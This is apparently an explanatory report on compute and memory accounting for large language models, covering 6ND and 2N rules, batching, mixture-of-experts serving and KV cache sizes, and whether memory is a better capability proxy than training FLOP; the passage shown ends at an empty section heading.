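# Memory demand of mixture-of-experts and reasoning models, and whether memory measures AI capability better than training FLOP

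## How arithmetic and memory are counted in training and running a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text using a very large set of stored numbers. Training and running one both require arithmetic, which processors perform, and memory, which holds the numbers and supplies them to the processors. To estimate how powerful a model is likely to be with one figure, people have mostly counted the arithmetic used to train it. Two newer kinds of model need much more memory per unit of arithmetic than earlier chatbots did. Mixture-of-experts models store far more numbers than they use on any one piece of text, and reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and keep a record of every step. One view is that memory has therefore become the better guide to what an AI system can do, while another is that it mostly indicates how many people an operator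 can serve at once. Judging between these views requires separating several quantities that are easy to confuse.

### Arithmetic: the 6ND and 2N rules

Training sets the values of a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers the model stores. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model multiplies a list of numbers representing that token by the model's weights and adds up the products. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Each of these is a floating-point operation (FLOP), so running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

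Training takes about three times as much. The model first makes the same forward pass. A backward pass then works out how the model's error would change if each weight changed a little. For every matrix of weights, this requires two more multiplications of the same size: one gives the correction to the weights, and the other carries the error signal back to the layer before. That adds 4 FLOP to the original 2. Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025), in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the Google DeepMind textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derive both rules:

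$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND \qquad\qquad C_{\text{run}} \approx 2N \text{ per token}$$

Here N is the number of active parameters, those the model uses on one token, and D is the number of training tokens. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. *Estimation*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts only the experts in use for a mixture-of-experts model, so weights that are idle on a given token add nothing to the training total.

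In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) calculates the training compute of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Six FLOP per parameter per token gives a total of about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Once trained, the same model uses two FLOP per parameter, or 7.6 billion FLOP, for each token it processes. It would have to process about 10 trillion tokens before running it had taken as much arithmetic as training it.

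The rules leave out attention, the step in which each token draws on information from earlier ones. This omission usually matters little because, by the textbook's estimate, attention dominates training arithmetic only when the number of tokens in the text exceeds about eight times the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. For a width of around 8,000, that threshold is about 64,000 tokens.

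If a developer keeps N and D secret, an outsider can estimate training FLOP from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that peak they achieved. Epoch AI puts that fraction at 30–50% for large training runs. FLOP is a quantity of arithmetic, and FLOP/s is a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which at 312 trillion FLOP/s performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

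Which operations count as training is less settled, so two careful people can report different training FLOP for the same model. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the main run on a large body of text, partly because the fine-tuning that followed usually added around 1%. The European Commission counts more operations for the most powerful models. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, the arithmetic used to generate all 100 counts. The choice made little difference in 2024, but it makes more now because reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts at tasks) has grown in relative importance, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes.

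### Memory: capacity and bandwidth

While a model runs, its weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory placed beside the AI chip. HBM's capacity is how many bytes it can hold, which determines which models and workloads fit, as SemiAnalysis' *High-bandwidth memory* explains. Its bandwidth is how many bytes per second can move between it and the processor. The H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, has 80 gigabytes of capacity and 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

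The number format changes how much memory a model needs but not its training FLOP count. The Commission and Epoch AI both count an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although 16-bit numbers take up twice the memory. A dense model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, which fits on one H100 with 10 gigabytes to spare. At 16 bits it takes up 140 gigabytes and needs at least two chips.

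### Prefill, decode and the balance point

A model answers in two phases. In prefill, it can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are available from the start. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. The model stores an internal representation of every earlier token in the key-value (KV) cache and reads this cache each time it generates a new token.

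By the 2N rule, a token takes about the same arithmetic in prefill as in decode, but the two phases differ in how many tokens they process each time the chip reads the weights. In prefill, one pass over the weights can process a prompt of thousands of tokens. In decode for a single user, the chip has to read every active weight from memory for each token it produces, and it uses each weight only once per read.

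Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations performed divided by the number of bytes moved from memory. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte and is used in two operations per token, so single-user decode has an intensity of about 2. With 16-bit weights, the intensity is about 1. Processing a 4,000-token prompt has an intensity in the thousands.

Every chip has a balance point, which is its arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. A task whose intensity falls below that point leaves the arithmetic units waiting for data, and engineers call it memory-bound. Above the point the task is compute-bound, and faster memory would not help. For the H100, NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but a footnote on NVIDIA's datasheet halves the figure for ordinary use. The larger number assumes that at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, a pattern that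 Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe. That leaves 1,979 trillion:

$$\frac{1{,}979 \times 10^{12} \text{ operations/s}}{3.35 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes/s}} \approx 590 \text{ operations per byte}$$

So the chip needs about 590 operations for each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy, and single-user decode supplies 2. Modeling in *LIMINAL* (2025) similarly finds that decode at small batch sizes uses 1% or less of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Prefill exceeds the 590-operation threshold, so it is limited by arithmetic instead of memory bandwidth. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode in the Qwen3 model moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP as prefill.

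### Why operators batch

The chip can do more arithmetic per byte by advancing many conversations together. It fetches each weight once and applies it to B conversations before fetching the next, where B is the batch size. For a dense model with N 8-bit weights, the chip moves N bytes and performs 2BN operations, so the intensity is 2B operations per byte. Setting 2B equal to 590 gives a batch size of about 295.

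*All About Rooflines* (2025), an earlier chapter of the DeepMind textbook, gives almost the same batch size for 16-bit numbers on the H100, about 298. The results agree because moving from 8 to 16 bits halves the chip's speed and doubles the bytes per weight, which halves both the balance point and the intensity. Using 8-bit weights with 16-bit arithmetic, however, halves the required batch size.

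If we ignore the KV cache, one H100 takes 20.9 milliseconds to read the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model (70 gigabytes divided by 3.35 terabytes per second). This time is the same for any batch size, but the amount of arithmetic increases with the batch.

| Batch size | Reading weights (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Tokens per second | Share of arithmetic in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 0.07 | 48 | 0.3% |
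| 32 | 20.9 | 2.3 | about 1,500 | 11% |
| 295 | 20.9 | 20.9 | about 14,100 | 100% |
| 590 | 20.9 | 41.7 | about 14,100 | 100% |

Up to a batch of 295, adding users doesn't change the step time of 20.9 milliseconds or the 48 tokens per second each user receives, and the time spent reading the weights is shared among more users. Beyond that, total tokens per second stops rising and each user receives tokens more slowly. Real chips fall short of these limits; the textbook gives a figure of 80–85% of peak arithmetic for the H100.

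In Dwarkesh Patel's *Reiner Pope* (2026), a recorded blackboard lecture, Pope, the chief executive of the chip startup MatX, says that an operator who does not batch can pay up to a thousand times more per token. The dense example above gives a penalty of about 295 times. Expert models need even larger batches because they read many weights that any one token does not use. Pope also gives a balance point of "around 300" for most GPUs, which differs from the 590 above because he counts multiplications per weight fetched, while the 590 counts multiplications and additions per byte.

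The KV cache is what spoils the bargain. Each conversation has its own, so a bigger batch does nothing to spread its cost. For a single conversation, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) writes the shortest possible time per decoded token as

$$t_{\min} = \frac{W + K}{\text{bandwidth}}$$

where W is the bytes of weights and K the bytes of KV cache. With B conversations of similar length, W stays put and K becomes BK. The caches also take up room. In the example, 295 conversations would have to share the 10 gigabytes left beside the weights, about 34 megabytes each. An operator can therefore run out of capacity well before reaching the balance point. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) shows both effects on three models at batches from 1 to 64: intensity rises with the batch, and so does the demand for memory.

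In ordinary workloads, prefill is compute-bound and decode is memory-bound, but very short or long prompts and large batches can be exceptions. *SPAD* (2025) finds by modeling that prefill is sensitive to bandwidth when the prompt is only 64 tokens, which is consistent with an arithmetic intensity of about 128 FLOP per byte at 8 bits. Very long prompts also push prefill toward memory limits, through attention. At a batch size of 256, the specialized decode chips in *SPAD* perform worse than ordinary H100s because decode starts to need more arithmetic throughput.

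### What a capability proxy has to do

A capability proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for what an AI system can do. Regulators already use training FLOP this way, and none of the threshold rules that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares imposes a duty based on the arithmetic used to run a model. Heim and Koessler say a useful proxy should, among other things, track capability and risk, be cheap to measure, and be something outsiders can check. Three tests matter most for comparing training FLOP with memory.

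One test of a capability measure is whether it rises with capability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) applied this test to training FLOP in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They regressed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, against each model's training FLOP, release period and developer. Training FLOP explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier but 32% across all 809 models, and two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they turned training FLOP into a score. A proxy can evidently track the leading models well and still be a poor way to rank two ordinary ones, so any claim for memory needs to specify which models it covers. The study computes training FLOP as 6ND, which leaves out whatever a model gains from thinking longer when it runs.

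When developers publish nothing about a training run, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. It warns analysts to exclude those estimates when they study how benchmark scores relate to FLOP, because part of the correlation would come from the estimation method.

A second test is whether anyone can estimate the quantity before the model exists. Training FLOP passes this test because a developer can estimate it from the planned parameters and tokens, or from the chips and weeks set aside for training. Heim and Koessler reject capability evaluations and user numbers as early filters because both become available too late. Memory passes only partly. The space for the weights follows from the planned parameter count and number format, but the space for KV caches depends on how many people use the model and how long their conversations run.

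The remaining test is whether the quantity distinguishes frontier developers, which have unusually capable models, from large operators, which may be running unremarkable ones for millions of people. Training FLOP does not change with the number of users. Heim and Koessler treat reach separately, and suggest pairing training FLOP with user numbers to catch the most widely used models. Total memory, however, grows with reach. A thousand copies of the 70-billion-parameter model fill 70 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter, and each copy is as capable as the first. One model with 70 trillion parameters would also fill 70 terabytes, and a measure of capability has to give those two cases different values.

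## Why expert models need more memory per unit of arithmetic

In a dense model, storage and arithmetic rise together. With 8-bit weights, the model stores half a byte for every operation it performs on a token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, storage can grow without a matching rise in arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, stores about nine bytes per operation. DeepSeek has published enough about how it built, trained and served the model to show where the extra memory goes and what it costs.

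### How the router works

In each layer of a language model, attention is followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token by itself. An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward block with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that chooses among them. In V3, a token passes through such a layer like this:

1. The token leaves attention as a list of 7,168 numbers.
2. The router, a small matrix learned in training, turns that list into 256 scores, one for each routed expert in the layer.
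3. The layer picks eight high-scoring experts and skips the other 248.
4. Those eight process the token, and so does a shared expert that processes every token.
5. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to the routed experts with higher scores, and passes the sum on.

The next layer has its own router and 256 experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that routers choose experts at every layer for every token, so consecutive words of one answer can use quite different weights. The first three of V3's 61 layers have ordinary feed-forward blocks, and the other 58 have experts.

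*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts the parameters layer by layer. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or about 44 million parameters. The nine experts that process a token therefore have 396 million parameters in total, exactly as many as the dense feed-forward block in each of the first three layers. So an expert layer does no more feed-forward arithmetic than a dense layer, but it stores 257 experts with 11.3 billion parameters, over 28 times as many as the dense block.

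The routed experts in the 58 layers hold about 654 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. The other 17 billion are in attention, the shared experts, the three ordinary blocks and the vocabulary tables, and V3 uses all of them for every token. It also uses eight routed experts per layer, which together hold about 20 billion parameters, for a total of 37 billion per token.

### DeepSeek-V3 beside two dense models

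DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, that took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares V3 with two hypothetical dense models trained on the same tokens, one with V3's total parameter count and one with its active parameter count.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training FLOP | Weights at 8 bits |
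|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 671 GB |
| Dense, V3's total size | 671 billion | 671 billion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 671 GB |
| Dense, V3's active size | 37 billion | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 37 GB |

The large dense model needs as much memory for its weights as V3 but 18 times the training FLOP. The small one needs the same training FLOP as V3 but an eighteenth of the weight memory. If V3's ability lies somewhere between theirs, training FLOP understates it by equating V3 with the small model, and weight memory overstates it by equating V3 with the large one. This comparison doesn't show how much the extra stored parameters raise V3's ability.

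In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek's Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) put training at about 250 billion FLOP per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens, slightly more than the 222 billion given by the 6N rule. Attention accounts for most of the difference, and including it brings total training compute to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, they give 2,448 billion FLOP per token, almost ten times V3's figure, although Llama stores fewer parameters.

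### What batching does to an expert model

For a single user, V3 is cheap to run. Generating a token requires reading only the 37 billion active parameters, so the chips move as many bytes and do as much arithmetic as they would for the small dense model. The advantage shrinks as users join, because each new token mostly goes to experts that the others aren't using. If routing is even and independent, the share of a layer's routed experts that a batch of B tokens touches is

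$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{8}{256}\right)^{B}$$

For a batch of 32, this is about 64%. The next table shows the consequences for V3 at 8 bits, again ignoring the KV cache.

| Batch size | Routed experts touched | Weights read per step | Weights read per token | V3, operations per byte | Dense model, operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 37 GB | 37 GB | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 22% | 164 GB | 20 GB | 3.6 | 16 |
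| 32 | 64% | 434 GB | 14 GB | 5.5 | 64 |
| 128 | 98% | 660 GB | 5 GB | 14 | 256 |
| 5,350 | 100% | 671 GB | 0.13 GB | 590 | 10,700 |

A dense model reads the same weights at batch 32 as at batch 1, but DeepSeek-V3 reads almost 12 times as many bytes. If reading weights is the bottleneck, each user's next token therefore takes almost 12 times as long. *The economics of speculative decoding* finds the same pattern in the later DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which uses six of 256 routed experts per token. At small batches, adding tokens barely reduces the amount of weight data read per token.

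Past a batch of about 128, nearly every expert is in use and the bytes per step stop growing. V3 then gains from batching as a dense model does, but it performs far fewer operations per byte at the same batch size. It needs a batch of about 5,350 to reach the H100's balance point of 590 operations per byte, 18 times the 295 that a dense model needs.

Even that figure is an average over the whole model. Attention weights serve every token in the batch, while a routed expert processes only one token in 32. The batch has to be about 9,400 tokens for the routed experts alone to reach the balance point. *MoE Decoding Is Two Different Workloads*, a blog post on a serving system from ByteDance, gives a smaller example using Mixtral 8x22B, which sends each token to two of eight experts. On NVIDIA's older A100 chip, a batch of 156 tokens would keep the arithmetic units busy for a dense model, but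 each Mixtral expert gets only 39 of those tokens and runs at 25% of peak.

The required batch also depends on the chip. *Together with SGLang* (2025), from LMSYS, the group behind the open-source serving software SGLang, describes running DeepSeek models on NVIDIA's H20. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against 1,979 trillion for the H800, the H100 variant that DeepSeek used. With about 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the H20 has a balance point of 74 operations per byte, which V3 reaches at a batch of about 670. A slower processor needs a smaller batch to be fully used, but it produces fewer tokens. LMSYS reports 5,700 output tokens per second from an eight-chip server.

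### The argument that dense models are cheaper to serve

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), in *The qs Inequality*, take this arithmetic further. Both are researchers at the chipmaker AMD, and they argue that MoE is best seen as a way to save on training, with operators perhaps distilling the result into a dense model before serving it. (Distilling means training one model to imitate another.)

Their argument turns on reuse, the number of tokens that share each read of a weight. In a dense model, reuse equals the batch size B. In an MoE model with E experts, k of them active, each expert processes on average

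$$B_{\text{expert}} = \frac{Bk}{E}$$

tokens per step. The idle experts also take up memory that could otherwise hold KV caches, so fewer conversations fit and B itself falls. The paper's name for this is a "double penalty".

To compare costs fairly, Adhinarayanan and Jayasena need a dense model that is as good as the MoE model. They assume it has q times the MoE model's active parameters. They write s for k/E, the share of experts in use, and W for the weights active on one token. The MoE model then reads W/(Bs) bytes of feed-forward weights per token and the dense model reads qW/B. Dividing the first by the second gives

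$$\frac{\text{MoE bytes per token}}{\text{dense bytes per token}} \approx \frac{1}{qs}$$

Under the qs inequality, an MoE model moves more weight bytes per token than its dense rival when qs is less than 1. Here qs is the size of the dense rival divided by the total size of the MoE model, counting only feed-forward weights. Once a batch is large enough to use every expert, both models read all their stored weights, so the larger model reads more.

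The value of q comes from experiments on much smaller models. DeepSpeed-MoE, a 2022 project, compared dense models with MoE models that had the same active size and the same training compute. With 1.3 billion active parameters, the dense model reached a loss (prediction error) of 2.34 and the MoE model 2.12. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena then use a published scaling law in which loss falls as the 0.076 power of model size, and ask how much larger the dense model would have to be to catch up:

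$$q = \left(\frac{2.34}{2.12}\right)^{1/0.076} \approx 3.7$$

A pair with 350 million active parameters gives a q of 5.3. The paper sets q at 5 and applies it to V3, which has 28 times as many active parameters as the larger test model. The formula is also very sensitive because it raises a ratio to the power of 13, so a 1% change in relative loss changes q by about 14%.

An error in q would change the size of V3's handicap more than its direction. At large batches, V3 would read fewer bytes than its dense equal only if the dense model had more than 671 billion parameters. A dense model of that size, trained on the same tokens with 18 times the FLOP, would very probably be better than V3. So qs is below 1 for almost any MoE model that uses a small share of its experts. The inequality is therefore sound, but it doesn't help much in deciding which MoE models to avoid.

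The headline result, from a cost model, is that the dense model runs 4.5 times as fast as V3 at a context of about 128,000 tokens. The simulation uses 64 accelerators, each with 180 gigabytes of memory and 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and fills the memory with as many conversations as fit, which is 244 for V3 and 267 for the dense model. Each V3 expert then processes fewer than eight tokens per step, while each dense weight is used for all 267.

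| Context length (tokens) | V3 batch | Dense batch | Modelled dense advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31,349 | 34,263 | 2.1× |
| 16,000 | 1,959 | 2,141 | 5.3× |
| 128,000 | 244 | 267 | 4.5× |
| 1 million | 30 | 33 | 4.2× |
| 16 million | 1 | 1 | 1.0× |

The causes differ from row to row. At 128,000 tokens, memory traffic explains nearly all of the gap. At 1,000 tokens, V3's batch is so large that each expert processes almost 1,000 tokens, so weight reuse is no longer a problem. V3 does a tenth of the dense model's arithmetic there but still does worse, because the cost model gives 17 times as much weight to sending V3's tokens between chips as to computing on them.

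Two of the paper's assumptions favour the dense model. First, the paper sets the dense model's size at q × s × total parameters, with s as 8/256. For V3, with q as 5, that gives about 105 billion parameters. But V3's active share is larger than 8/256, because attention and the shared experts serve every token, and five times its 37 billion active parameters is 185 billion. Second, the paper considers expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips, only up to groups of eight.

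The dispute comes down to how large a batch operators can assemble, because speed depends on arithmetic as well as bytes read. Once a batch is big enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, the dense model's extra active parameters slow it down. At a batch of about 1,070 on H100s, the 185-billion-parameter dense model's arithmetic takes as long as reading all 671 gigabytes of V3's weights, ignoring caches and network delays. V3 is faster above that batch size, and the dense model is faster below it, except at very small batches, where most of V3's experts sit idle. With the paper's 105-billion-parameter dense model, the crossover is near 1,900.

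### How DeepSeek serves the model

DeepSeek uses very large batches. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an English version of the company's account of the system behind V3 and its reasoning model R1, gives the same reason as the arithmetic above, which is that with only 8 of 256 experts active, the overall batch must be very large for each expert to get enough tokens. For decode, DeepSeek spreads one copy of the model's experts over 18 nodes, or 144 GPUs. It duplicates 32 heavily used experts, bringing the total to 288 per layer. Each GPU therefore holds two routed experts per layer, plus the shared one. Prefill runs on separate groups of 32 GPUs, with nine routed experts per layer on each GPU.

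Spreading the experts across this many GPUs leaves more memory on each one for conversations' KV caches. Based on the layer-by-layer parameter counts, each of the 144 GPUs holds about 22 gigabytes of weights at 8 bits, which leaves up to 58 of its 80 gigabytes for KV caches and working data. If 16 GPUs shared the model instead, each would hold about 58 gigabytes of weights and have 22 left. The drawback of using more GPUs is that each needs its own copy of the attention weights, so the weights across all 144 GPUs add up to about 3.2 terabytes, nearly five times the size of the model.

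DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) reports an average of 14,800 output tokens per second per H800 node in production. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so each node served about 700 conversations at once, and an 18-node group served about 12,700. Each expert would then process about 400 tokens per step, compared with fewer than eight in the AMD cost model's 128,000-token case.

An outside team has come close to reproducing the system. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes decode on 72 H100s, with 256 conversations per GPU and 2,000-token inputs. Each node produced 22,282 tokens per second, 5.2 times as many as when pairs of nodes each ran their own copy of the model. LMSYS attributes most of the gain to batches four times as large, which fit because each GPU held fewer weights. The tradeoff was slower output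 for each user, with about a tenth of a second between tokens. vLLM, another open-source serving project, reports 2,200 tokens per second per GPU on newer H200 chips, or about 17,600 per node.

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that, like DeepSeek, spread experts across many chips in production. A cost model that only covers groups of up to eight chips leaves out this arrangement.

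Large batches don't remove every bottleneck. By the 2N rule, 14,800 tokens per second is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, only 7% of an H800 node's peak at 8 bits. This estimate leaves out attention, which, according to Zhao and colleagues, usually takes most of the time in long conversations. Much of the remaining time goes to moving tokens between GPUs. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) concludes that V3's sparse experts and unusually compact KV cache together make large batches efficient, and that the remaining limits are the network and uneven load.

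Zhao and colleagues calculate the speed limit that the network places on V3. They assume one expert per device and 32 tokens on each. Sending those tokens to nine experts and collecting the results takes about 121 microseconds per layer over DeepSeek's links. The system alternates between two half-batches so that one can compute while the other communicates, which doubles the time per layer. Over 61 layers, the total is 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second. On NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs with links 18 times as fast, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. DeepSeek designed the router around the network limit by sorting the experts into eight groups, one per node, and allowing each token to use at most four groups.

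Routing is less even in practice than the batching table assumes. LMSYS found that a small subset of experts is used heavily while most are used little, and the whole group of GPUs has to wait for the busiest one. Placing and duplicating experts to even out the load made decode 2.54 times as fast.

These measurements don't refute the AMD result at 128,000 tokens, because they come from much shorter conversations. The average output token in DeepSeek's service had about 5,000 tokens before it. At 128,000 tokens, each conversation's cache would need around 9 gigabytes, so even the 144-GPU group would have room for fewer than 900 conversations, or about 27 tokens per expert. That is below the crossover, so a good dense model might well be cheaper to serve there. For the traffic DeepSeek was serving in early 2025, wide expert parallelism had largely solved the reuse problem, but each copy of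 the model required 144 GPUs.

Over one day in February 2025, DeepSeek's service used an average of about 227 nodes and generated 168 billion tokens. Together, those nodes had about 145 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, more than 200 times the 671 gigabytes needed to hold the model's weights.

### Small batches and cheaper memory

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena concede that MoE models do better than dense ones as the batch size approaches one. In their analysis, this would take contexts of tens of millions of tokens, but only because they assume an operator who always fills the memory with conversations. Someone running a model at home has a batch size of one at any context length. Zhao and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters per token. It reaches nearly 20 tokens per second on a personal computer with a suitable chip, while dense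 models of similar ability, with around 70 billion parameters, manage fewer than ten.

At small batches, the idle experts don't need to be in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, keep the experts in a server's ordinary memory, which costs about $3 per gigabyte against about $30 for HBM. The server's processor runs the experts, and a consumer graphics card handles attention. Their system runs the full 8-bit DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as V3, at 21.5 tokens per second, about as fast as DeepSeek's own service delivered to each user. The number of users is limited because each additional request activates more experts, which slows everyone down at small batches.

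Operators running large batches can also free GPU memory by compressing or moving idle experts. A model runs its layers in a fixed order, so at any moment the experts in most layers are idle. *FluxMoE* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps expert weights compressed in GPU memory or stored in ordinary memory, restores each layer's experts shortly before the layer runs, and uses the freed space for KV caches. On eight H20s, it ran GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model, up to 7.2 times as fast as standard software that kept every expert loaded. The gain applies to jobs with large batches and long outputs, which are limited by cache space.

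All of an MoE model's parameters have to be stored somewhere, but the operator has some choice over how much HBM the model needs. Someone who knows only the total parameter count could therefore overestimate that amount considerably.

### Total and active parameters in recent open models

Developers have mostly moved toward storing more parameters for each one they use. The total and active parameter counts for the two older DeepSeek models come from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, those for K2 from *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and those for Large 3 from its French developer, Mistral (2025). LMSYS (2026) gives the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the developers' reports, gives the active count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and both counts for Kimi K3.

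| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
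| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |

DeepSeek's ratio of total to active parameters has tripled in two generations, but not every developer's has risen. Mistral's Large 3, since replaced by Large 4, stayed close to DeepSeek V3's proportions. Moonshot's ratio fell slightly from K2 to K3 because active parameters more than tripled while the total rose less than threefold. The models activate a smaller share of their routed experts than of their total parameters. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, K3 activates 16 of its 896 routed experts, or one in 56, compared with one in 32 for V3.

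Memory has grown more slowly than parameter counts because developers now release weights in formats that use fewer bits per weight. V4-Pro stores its expert weights at 4 bits, so its 1.6 trillion parameters need a little over 0.8 terabytes. That is about a fifth more than V3 needs at 8 bits, although V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters. K3, also at 4 bits, needs at least 1.4 terabytes.

V4-Pro still shows a trade-off between speed for a single user and total output across many users. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens per second for a single user on one node of eight H20s. A configuration tuned for total output, with the experts spread over 16 GPUs, reaches 4,670 tokens per second per node.

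Kimi K2 ranks below DeepSeek-V3 by training FLOP but well above it by weight memory at equal precision. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which with 32 billion active parameters comes to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pre-training. That is about 10% less than for V3, although K2 has almost 50% more parameters.

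## Why long reasoning fills memory

A model's weights take up the same amount of memory however long its answer is, but its KV cache grows with every token it reads or writes, including all the intermediate steps of a reasoning model. Each conversation also needs its own cache. The total memory these caches take up depends on the length of the text, the number of conversations and, to a surprising degree, how the developer designed the model's attention.

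### What the cache holds

Attention lets a model use earlier text when it works on the current token. In each layer, the model multiplies the list of numbers representing a token by three matrices, which gives three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. The key works like the label on a file, the value like the file's contents, and the query like a search term. To write a new token, the model goes through these steps in every layer:

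1. It computes the query, key and value of the latest token.
2. It multiplies that query with the key of every token so far, which gives each of those tokens a score.
3. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.
4. It adds up the values in proportion to their shares and passes the total to the rest of the layer.

In symbols, with q for the new query, K and V for all the keys and values so far, and d for the length of a key, the total is

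$$o = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where softmax is the function that turns scores into shares. Suppose a model writes "let x be 12" early in a solution and needs x again 20,000 tokens later. Nothing tells it in advance which earlier line will matter, so standard attention compares the new query with every key.

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it, so later text cannot change them. The model can therefore compute each key and value once and store them in a cache. It can discard the query, which only the current token uses. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token. Over a 30,000-token answer, that would take about 15,000 times as much arithmetic by the 2N rule. With the cache, the model has to read the stored keys and values from memory at every step.

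### How many bytes each token adds

Each layer runs several copies of this process side by side, called heads, and each head has its own query. In the original design, each head also has its own key and value. Many models now use grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one key-value head. The cache then grows by

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times L \times n_{kv} \times d \times w$$

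where L is the number of layers, n_kv the number of key-value heads in each layer, d the length of a key or value, and w the number of bytes per stored number. The 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and keys of 128 numbers. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, each token adds

$$2 \times 126 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 516{,}096 \text{ bytes}$$

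or about 516 KB. The model has 128 query heads per layer, so without sharing the figure would be 16 times as large, over 8 MB per token.

DeepSeek-V3 uses a different method, multi-head latent attention (MLA). In each layer it stores one compressed list of 512 numbers, from which all the heads can recover their keys and values, plus 64 numbers that carry information about the token's position. That makes 576 numbers per layer:

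$$61 \times 576 \times 2 = 70{,}272 \text{ bytes}$$

Zhao and colleagues list the same two sizes, 516.096 KB and 70.272 KB. They also give 327.68 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B, a GQA model with about a ninth of V3's parameters but almost five times its cache per token, so a model's cache size can't be inferred from its parameter count. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and writer, also calculates 70,272 bytes for V3 in his reference page *KV cache calculations*. He warns that a server's memory use will differ from the formula's result if its software expands the compressed list into full keys and values.

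The cache for a whole conversation is the cache per token multiplied by the number of tokens. At 131,072 tokens, a common maximum length, Llama's cache takes up about 68 gigabytes, which would nearly fill an H100, and V3's takes up about 9. It would take 73 such conversations for V3's caches to match the size of its 8-bit weights, so one long chain of thought adds little to the memory V3 needs, and the memory fills up when an operator runs many chains at once.

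### A server with eight H200s

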